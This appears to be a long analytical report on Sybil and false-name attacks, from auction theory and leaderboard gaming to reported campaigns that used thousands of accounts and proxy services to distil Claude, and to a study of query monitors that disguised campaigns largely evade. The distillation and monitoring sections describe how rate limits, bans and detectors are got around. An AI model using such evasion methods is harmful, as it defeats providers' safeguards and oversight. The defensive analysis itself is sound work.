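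The bidder can go further by bidding 8 under each name. Each payment then falls to 8 − 8 = 0. Even someone who valued the goods at only 1 each could win both for free, as long as nobody else bid on either one separately. The seller would earn nothing, and the rival who valued the pair at 8 would get neither.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no other pricing rule can fully fix this, because no combinatorial auction can be both false-name-proof and Pareto efficient. Pareto efficient here means that the goods always go where their total value is highest. The proof works with the numbers above. First, suppose two separate bidders each value one good at 6, and the rival values the pair at 8. An efficient auction must give the two bidders the goods, and either would still win by bidding slightly above 2. So the auction cannot charge either of them more than about 2, because a bidder charged more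 would gain by bidding less.

Next, suppose one bidder values both goods at 6 each. This bidder could split into two names and pay about 4, so a false-name-proof auction cannot charge the bidder more than about 4 for bidding under one name. Finally, suppose the bidder values the goods at only 3 each. An efficient auction must now let the rival win, since 8 is more than 6. But the bidder can claim to value the goods at 6 each, win both and pay about 4 for goods worth 6. Honest bidding is therefore not the best strategy, which contradicts the definition of false-name-proof.

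The theorem applies when an auction sells at least two goods and its rule must work for any valuations, including those of a rival who wants two of the goods only as a pair. It also assumes that bidders may stay out, that they can invent names but cannot use a real competitor's, and that the auctioneer cannot tell which names belong to the same bidder.

VCG is safe from false names under narrower conditions. Yokoo and colleagues show that bidders can't profit from false names if each additional bidder always adds less to the total value the more bidders are already present. This holds, for instance, when the goods are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives another sufficient condition, which concerns only the other bidders: an extra good adds less to their combined value the more goods they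 already have. The rival in the example violates this condition because the first good adds nothing and the second adds 8.

A false-name-proof auction can still be open to collusion. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two goods and two real bidders, in which VCG is safe against false names. One bidder values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins their favourite, pays 8 and gains 2. If both pretend to want only their favourite, each pays nothing and gains 10. A sale can also be safe against collusion but open to false names. If a seller sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from those willing to pay it, no group of real buyers gains by lying, but a buyer with ten names gets ten entries in the draw.

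### Large markets and referral rewards

A large market offers some protection because one small participant can barely move the prices, but it protects against Sybil attacks only if each principal, not just each identity, is small relative to the market. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies BRACE, a design for trading bundles of indivisible goods without money. Earlier work on BRACE showed that the most an identity can gain by misreporting its preferences shrinks toward zero as the number of identities grows. Nag proves the same for principals if the largest principal's share of all identities also shrinks toward zero.

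A principal that controls 100 of a market's 10,000 identities has a 1% share. If the market grows to a million identities and the principal expands to 10,000, it still has a 1% share and its influence on prices doesn't fade. It can then gain by coordinating false reports, if some price change it can cause would benefit it. Cheap agents make it easier for a principal to keep pace with a growing market.

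Nag also derives a charge per identity high enough to deter the attack. The main term of this charge falls roughly with the square root of the number of identities, so a market with 100 times as many identities needs about a tenth of the charge. The result depends on assumptions that BRACE does not guarantee, chiefly that each set of reports leads to a single set of prices and that these prices change smoothly. The formula also contains constants that an operator would have to estimate for its own market.

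Referral rewards give participants another reason to invent people. In a diffusion auction, the seller knows only a few buyers, who may invite their acquaintances. Each person they invite is a competitor, so the rules must reward invitations, and a buyer may then invite people who don't exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*, cite an earlier proof that if a Sybil-proof auction uses no randomness and never costs the seller money, there are cases in which both its revenue and the value of the good to the winner are arbitrarily low.

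Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit by choosing the winner at random. In their simplest version, the buyers form a chain in which each invites the next, and bids lie between 0 and 1. Each later buyer's probability of winning is the amount by which its bid exceeds the highest bid before it in the chain, and the first buyer wins with the remaining probability. With bids of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the probabilities are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The expected value of the good to the winner is 0.72, compared with 0.2 under earlier designs that give it to the first buyer.

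Inventing names doesn't help in this chain because the probabilities of winning depend on differences between bids. A buyer who raises the highest bid from 0.4 to 1 wins with probability 0.6. If the buyer invents another who bids 0.7 in between, each name wins with probability 0.3, for the same total of 0.6. The expected payments also add up to the same total. The rule is neutral to splitting for the same reason as a proportional one. Its drawbacks are that the best buyer loses 40% of the time in this example and that the seller earns nothing, since the winner's payment goes to the first buyer. Zhang and colleagues extend the design to other networks and give a version with some guaranteed revenue.

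### ImageNet's limit on submissions

Test servers in AI research are a simple case of a flat cap. The ImageNet challenge compared programs that recognise objects in photographs. Its organisers kept the correct answers for the test images secret and allowed two submissions a week. A team with more attempts can try many versions of a program and keep whichever happens to suit those images.

ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 of them within five days in March. Thirty accounts could together make 60 submissions a week, so a limit on each account would not necessarily have prevented this.

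dswalter, in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, quotes a defence by Ren Wu, a scientist at Baidu. Wu argued that the limit applied to each individual, and that the team's paper had five authors. On that reading the team could submit ten times a week, or about 240 times over the whole period, which would cover a total of 200. It would not cover 40 submissions in five days, and it doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts. The dispute nevertheless shows why a cap must specify whether it applies to an account, a person or an organisation.

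The organisers barred Baidu from the competition. AIwire (2015) reports that Baidu dismissed Wu, and that the company's own inquiry found a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. According to The Register (2015), Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, slightly below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%.

### The best of 27 entries

Extra entries are valuable even if all are equally good. Suppose that 27 copies of a model enter a test, and that each score equals the model's true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true quality. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors too high, compared with 0.56 for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the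 best of 100, so the first few extra entries bring most of the gain.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Visitors to this website enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. A provider could test many variants and publish only the one it preferred.

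This wasn't strictly a Sybil attack, because the operators knew which company had submitted each variant and permitted the practice. But readers of the leaderboard saw one score and couldn't tell how many attempts the company had made.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. They do overlap, as expected for identical models, but the leaderboard still ranked one copy higher, and a provider free to choose would publish the higher score.

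The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Later work supports an estimate close to LMArena's for models with many votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calculates that the best of 27 variants gains 45 points in a sample with a median of 163 votes per model. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the leaderboard, the projected gain is about 10 points. This decrease is expected in theory, because 21 times as many votes reduce the random error by a factor of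 4.6.

Ten points correspond to winning only about 51.4% of votes against an equal model, but the leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, a gap of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, ten points would move a model about three places.

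LMArena also argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a model's score combines 3,000 votes from testing with 3,000 new ones, about half of the original error remains. A score based only on new votes would avoid this error from the start. As a compromise, LMArena promised that when a provider has tested more than ten models in parallel, it will treat the published score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

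Private variants also collect prompts from the site's visitors, which a provider can use for training, and new votes don't remove this benefit. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. They propose that providers test at most three variants at a time and publish every score. LMArena says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more simply because they develop more models. Both sides have a stake, since several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

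The advantage of entering many variants is larger when AI models replace the human voters. More votes reduce the error from the choice of voters, but not the error from the choice of AI judge or the wording of its instructions. With one judge and one set of instructions, Messing projects that the best of 27 variants would still gain 41 points at 3,464 votes per model. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduces the projected gain to seven points.

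### Ranking one's own models

Publishing every score doesn't remove the incentive to submit copies, because a company can still advertise its best result. Hays and colleagues prove that under the Arena's ranking method, a producer with a real but uncertain chance of first place gains by submitting another copy of its model, given enough models and votes. If *n* producers have equally good models and one submits *k* copies while the others submit one each, its chance of coming first is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1), the same fraction it would get if a pot were divided equally among all the submissions. In simulations based on the Arena's ratings from January 2026, one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places.

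A remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank requires each producer to rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then lowers a model's score, if necessary, to the lowest score of any model its producer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies of a model score 1,052 and 1,069. Both scores stand if the producer ranked the higher-scoring copy first; otherwise, both copies get 1,052. The producer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average its best score is no higher than a single entry's.

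The leaderboard's operator must know which models come from the same producer, but doesn't have to detect copies. A company that entered a copy through an apparently unrelated firm would escape the correction. The method can also penalise honest producers. An unlucky score for one model can pull down another that the producer ranked below it. A producer that cares more about the second model therefore has a reason to misstate its ranking. Hays and colleagues propose a variant that ignores the producer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell two models apart.

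### Applying a rule to groups of identities

A more general fix is to group identities that appear to share a principal and apply the rule to the groups. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) develops this idea for markets that pay suppliers for data used to train AI models. A common way to divide the payment is by Shapley value, the average amount a supplier adds to the result over all the orders in which the suppliers could join.

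Suppose the data of A and B are worthless separately but worth $1 together. Whoever joins second adds the whole dollar, so the Shapley value gives each of them 50 cents. If A splits its data between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, whichever account joins last adds the dollar. Each account then receives a third, and A collects 67 cents. With *k* accounts, A would collect *k*/(*k* + 1) of the dollar. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof.

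A related formula, the Banzhaf value, removes the incentive to split in this example. It gives A 50 cents in total with two accounts and 37.5 cents with three. But its payments don't generally add up to the value of the data. When A has two accounts and B has one, the payments total only 75 cents.

If the market instead recognises that A's two accounts belong together, it can calculate one Shapley value for A's group and one for B, and each again receives 50 cents. Burnat and Davidson call this a quotient rule. They prove that splitting brings no gain if it leaves the groups and their data unchanged and the division of money within a group doesn't favour a member with more names.

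They tested the rule in a simulated market with eight suppliers, each with 60 examples. One supplier split its data among three accounts, with or without adding copies. The table shows its total payment as a multiple of what it would have received if it had acted honestly.

| Rule | Split among three accounts | Split with exact copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
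| Equal share per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value per account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value per group, grouped by similar data | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value per group, grouped by true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

When a data market pays a fixed amount per example, a seller gains nothing by just splitting its examples among several accounts, but it gains by submitting copies of them from each account. Grouping accounts with similar data catches the copies but misses a plain split, because those accounts hold different examples with nothing unusual in common. Detecting a split requires evidence about the accounts themselves, such as shared login details or similar behaviour.

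Some grouping errors help the attacker more than others. In another experiment, Burnat and Davidson started from the correct groups and introduced random mistakes. When the market only missed genuine links, the attacker's payment rose to at most 1.13 times the honest amount. When it wrongly linked unrelated suppliers at a rate of 40%, the payment rose to 2.46 times the honest amount, more than with no grouping.

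False links are so damaging here because the market divided each group's money equally among the names in it. If it wrongly groups an honest supplier with an attacker, the attacker gets half of the group's money with one name and three quarters with three. Under a query cap, a wrong link deprives strangers of part of their allowance, but under this payment rule the attacker also receives what they lose. Dividing each group's money by the amount of distinct data reduced the effect by more than half. Making the mistakes random is a simplification, since real errors would tend to fall on suppliers with similar data.

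An operator also has to decide how similar two items must be before it links them. For a collection of news articles, a similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower removed the gain from near-copies, while a threshold of 0.95 or higher left the attacker with up to 1.78 times the honest payment. For a collection of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. A market that applied a threshold chosen for one kind of data to another could therefore miss most of the copies or link unrelated suppliers.

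## How AI labs were reported to use thousands of accounts to copy Claude

Distillation means training a less capable AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the same method to copy abilities in far less time than it would take to develop them.

A competitor needs a great many answers to copy a model, and a provider limits how many each account can get. Splitting the queries among many accounts keeps each account under its rate limit, makes its traffic look ordinary, and ensures that banning one account stops only a small share of the queries. It can also save money when a plan charges a flat monthly fee. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese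 companies cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has published two reports on campaigns to copy the model. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese labs are officially allowed no access. A lab could get around that rule with one account under a false name, but the labs reportedly used thousands.

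### The reported numbers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and its answer, though Anthropic doesn't define the word. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so these averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the other two labs' roughly 23,000 accounts averaged fewer than 600.

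Anthropic also describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether these accounts are among the 24,000.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes Anthropic's letter to two senators. According to the letter, the operators had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

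Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese labs. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. It gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. Because the periods differ, the totals are a poor guide to which lab was most active. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averaged 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot.

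The table shows the averages wherever Anthropic gave a number of accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not given | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
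| Zhipu, one operation in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |

Many of these averages are unremarkable. An office worker might ask a chatbot six questions a day, and a coding agent can make hundreds of requests for a single task. If every account had sent the average number, a cap of 100 exchanges a day would have affected only Zhipu's operation and Alibaba's at its peak. To stop the 5,380 accounts in the last row, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer, including honest ones, to fewer than six exchanges a day.

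### Reconciling the figures for Alibaba

The total of 151 million exchanges is more than five times the figure in the letter, but the two periods overlap only from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place during the overlap, at least 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, over three times the letter's average of 640,000 but below the reported peak.

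Both figures can therefore be right if the campaign grew quickly after the letter. Anthropic may also have later linked more of the May traffic to Alibaba, which would raise the total without any growth in the campaign. The September report doesn't say how much of the increase came from each.

The account numbers differ in the other direction, from almost 25,000 in the letter to just over 3,500 at the peak. A campaign that keeps losing and replacing accounts uses far more of them over six weeks than on any one day. For example, one that keeps 3,500 accounts active and replaces each after a little over six days will use about 25,000 in 45 days. The September report also mentions two main pools of accounts. The first held nearly 5,000, and Anthropic gives no size for the second.

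### What ties the accounts to the labs

Some of Anthropic's evidence only links accounts to one another. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent their traffic at coordinated times, which suggests that one operator divided the work among them. However, a proxy service that pays for all its accounts the same way would leave similar traces, so the evidence may point to that service instead of the lab.

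Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific labs mainly by using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with evidence about the servers and networks involved, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

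The metadata is the strongest of this evidence, because an unrelated customer is unlikely to send requests whose metadata matches a particular lab's staff. The timing is weaker evidence. Many heavy users switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, so a quick switch doesn't distinguish a lab copying Claude from a software company only using it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic has published totals and described the kinds of evidence it used, but it hasn't released the metadata or identified the accounts. Its September report lists domains and a network address for a group of deceptive dating apps, so other companies can look for them, but Anthropic gave no such list for the distillation cases. Readers can't tell how many of the accounts belonged to innocent customers, how Anthropic separated a lab's requests from the rest of a proxy's traffic, or how often its "high confidence"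 attributions are wrong. Anthropic has a stake in the findings, since it competes with these labs and cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

What the labs gained is even harder to establish. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train several versions of Qwen, but only Alibaba knows how much those answers improved the models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the first American countermeasures, notes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work.

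Other companies have reported similar campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models on a wide scale. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. These reports make it more likely that such campaigns are common, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

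The advisory from the three agencies is closer to independent confirmation. It names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report. It also lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among those copied, so the agencies evidently had information from sources other than Anthropic. But it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either was released. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

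### Who is behind a request

A provider may link every account in a network and still not learn whose requests the accounts carry. Many of the labs reached Claude through proxy services, which their users call "transfer stations". Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If three labs share 3,000 accounts, it is correct to report that each lab used 3,000, but adding the three figures counts every account three times. The number of exchanges is a better measure, provided the investigator can tell which lab sent each one.

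Proxy services also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a request may appear under the name of a customer who never sent it. In other cases the registered user is a reseller. Anthropic found that one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages within days.

Anthropic reports that MiniMax, an AI lab, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to the lab. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect customers' exchanges for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for that purpose, because a reseller in China can charge most for models its customers can't buy directly. Anthropic doesn't explain how it traced the shell company to MiniMax.

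SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts that data vendors had collected from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Buying transcripts doesn't require an account with Anthropic. Even a provider that knew the principal behind every query would attribute these queries to the users or the applications, and none to SenseTime.

An AI lab's customers may also send requests to Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek reportedly did the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, but saved their conversations and later sent them to Claude.

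This practice can mislead an investigator who judges requests by their content. One request that DeepSeek passed on contained working login details for a Russian government database. Others came from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. The content of these requests suggests that a Russian contractor or a police supplier was using Claude, but DeepSeek chose to send them there and should answer for them. The customers were arguably victims, since their names, email addresses and company data went to a foreign firm, probably without their consent.

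### From banning accounts to acting against organisations

Banning accounts one at a time does little against an operator that can replace them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. An American phone verification costs 26 cents on average in the Cambridge index, so verifying 5,000 new accounts would cost $1,300. Even ten times that would be trivial for a company of Alibaba's size. Another operator, which supplied Claude to researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, lost its accounts in May 2026 and was back within days.

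Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to a specific organisation, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. If this works, an operator can't escape the evidence against its old accounts by opening a new one. However, any accounts that Anthropic fails to link to the organisation keep working. Mistakes also do more harm than under individual bans, because if Anthropic wrongly connects a group of customers to a lab, all of them lose access at once.

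Business customers register with Anthropic as organisations, but one customer can register several. The operator of the dating apps had what Anthropic calls a fleet of "throwaway organizations". A limit per organisation can therefore fail in the same way as a limit per account.

Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most honest customers never face the check, so it is less burdensome than asking everyone for documents, but it can't catch accounts that show no warning signs. If the signals picked out 80% of a pool of 5,000 accounts and all of those failed, the remaining 1,000 could still send about 860,000 exchanges a day at Alibaba's peak rate.

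Passing the check proves that a real person is willing to stand behind the account, but not who employs that person or whose requests the account will carry. Offers on the marketplace where AI agents hire people suggest that such a person can be hired for little money.

A lab blocked by one provider can also turn to a competitor. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The three agencies therefore recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare the suspicious activity they see. If ten providers each notice 300 suspicious queries a day, each may ignore them, but by sharing their data they would see all 3,000.

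Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limited how much of this information American AI companies shared in spring 2026, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety body. It argues that narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, and asks the government to say so publicly, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

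The agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful. This would be risky for wrongly suspected customers, who may never find out that their answers are slightly worse and so, unlike customers who lose an account, may not know to complain.

### Replies and criticism

Freifeld reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment about the letter in June. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company also did not immediately respond to requests for comment about the later findings.

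China's government has responded in more detail. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives its reply to American claims that Moonshot built Kimi K3, released in July 2026, by distilling US models. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and showed a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them.

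The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because neither Anthropic nor the ministry has published enough for outsiders to settle the matter. Pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer the accusation of using false accounts. The argument about timing is weaker because a lab can start copying a model before finishing its own. Anthropic says it saw MiniMax switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release, while MiniMax's own model was still in training.

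Chinese critics also question Anthropic's motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading companies. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. In the United States, Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the accusations. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is consistent about using other people's work, but not to who ran the accounts.

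### The American government's response

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would worry the Chinese labs. The campaign described in Anthropic's letter began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it.

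Existing export controls don't easily cover this kind of copying. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, says in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that querying a model over the internet does not count as exporting it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably inadequate too.

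The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted American models. The government would publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property.

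According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the bill covers "fraudulent account network providers" as well as labs. These providers help users in countries such as China get around regional restrictions. The government could therefore act against a proxy service without first proving which lab its customers worked for. The blacklist could also extend to certain majority-owned affiliates, which might include a shell company if investigators can establish who owns it.

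Such measures would also burden companies that have done nothing wrong. According to Just Security, American cloud providers and resellers would probably have to do more checks on their customers, and freezing a lab's property could affect firms that build products on its freely available models. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants a narrower bill that doesn't discourage legitimate research.

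The government has so far imposed few penalties. In June, Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Washington to pass the bill. A joint report published that month by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models, and recommended penalties for those who extract them.

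## Linking accounts by their behaviour

Payment methods and request metadata provided much of the evidence for linking accounts in the cases that Anthropic reported. A careful operator can remove most of that evidence, but the provider still sees the content and timing of each account's requests and how its agents carry out a task. This behaviour can show that accounts are related, but they can be related in several ways.

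### Same software, same campaign or same principal

Two accounts use the same software if the same AI model or program drives them. They belong to the same campaign if they work on parts of one task. They share a principal if one person or organisation should answer for both. Principal accounting requires knowing which accounts share a principal, and behaviour alone rarely establishes this.

Thousands of unrelated developers use the same coding tool, so shared software is weak evidence that accounts belong to the same principal. A campaign can involve several principals, as when several labs sent requests through the same proxy accounts. One principal can also run two campaigns, which may look unrelated because they use different software.

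An investigator can track a campaign without knowing who runs it. Anthropic gives internal labels to the actors it sees abusing its models, and calls these actors Generative Threat Groups. To name MiniMax as the lab behind one campaign, Anthropic needed other evidence, including metadata and MiniMax's public product plans.

### How queries become topic profiles

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks what a provider can learn from queries alone. The October study uses WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar developed the method on about a million messages from 98,331 internet addresses over 56 weeks, then tested the finished version once on 17 later weeks. The log doesn't identify accounts, so Khilar treats each address as one account.

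For each test, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts in a week's traffic with 50 colluding ones. Together these sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so none was unusually busy. In the main undisguised campaign, the queries were maths problems from a public dataset for training AI models.

The monitor works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so queries on similar topics get similar numbers.
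2. The monitor combines each account's queries into a topic profile and measures how it differs from the traffic of the previous four weeks. An account that asks about popular topics in the usual proportions differs only by chance.
3. It compares the profiles of all the accounts and picks the group that deviates most strongly in the same direction.
4. It scores this group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 99% of past weeks.

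If large deviations count for more than small ones in the third step, a student who asks only about chemistry homework may dominate the comparison. Khilar therefore developed hollowed selection, a version that ignores the size of each account's deviation and compares only directions. If 1.5% of ordinary queries concern maths, an account with 90% maths queries deviates about twice as far as one with 45%, but in the same direction.

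The score compares how concentrated the group's queries are at two scales:

*T* = ln *S*(broad) − ln *S*(narrow).

*S* is 1 for unrelated queries and larger for similar ones. For example, 50 accounts that ask about different maths problems might have a broad concentration of 30 and a narrow one of 1.5, for a score of ln(30/1.5), or about 3.0. A group that pastes almost identical text might have a concentration of 30 on both measures, for a score of zero.

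Khilar expected this score to single out machine-generated datasets with duplicates removed, but the experiments contradicted this. In the development weeks, the original version caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people, but only 79% of those that used generated ones. The score detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their purpose.

### The benign-coordination barrier

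Ordinary users also act alike. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. To be noticed, a campaign must look more unusual than every group of ordinary users active that week. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If a monitor scores how unusual each group looks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier is the score that any ordinary group exceeds in only one week in 100.

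A monitor that uses only queries cannot distinguish a campaign from a group of ordinary users who behave exactly like it, and this limits how often it can catch the campaign. Suppose that such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability *d* also flags the group with probability *d*, so the group alone causes false alarms in π × *d* of weeks. If the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, *d* can be at most α/π. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of five and the false-alarm limit is 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

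Proxy services may be an example, because their requests come from real users. If each proxy account's traffic looks like an ordinary customer's, analysing the queries cannot identify the account. Khilar did not simulate this case. A proxy account that mixes many people's conversations might still look different from one person's account.

A campaign that differs slightly from ordinary use can still be caught eventually. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average, where *D* measures how much a typical week's score differs from its usual pattern. At α = 1%, detection takes about five weeks when *D* is 1 and about 46 weeks when *D* is 0.1.

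The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared how alike the accounts were with how alike they would be if their queries were shuffled among them. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so a provider has to keep measuring its own traffic.

### Results on 17 unseen weeks

The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in samples of 64 to 252 accounts. The original version gives more weight to large deviations. Hollowed selection compares only directions, and the last version extends it by checking up to 20 groups a week.

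| Activity | Original version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Disguised campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign built to resemble ordinary use | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest test of a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest test of a model from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
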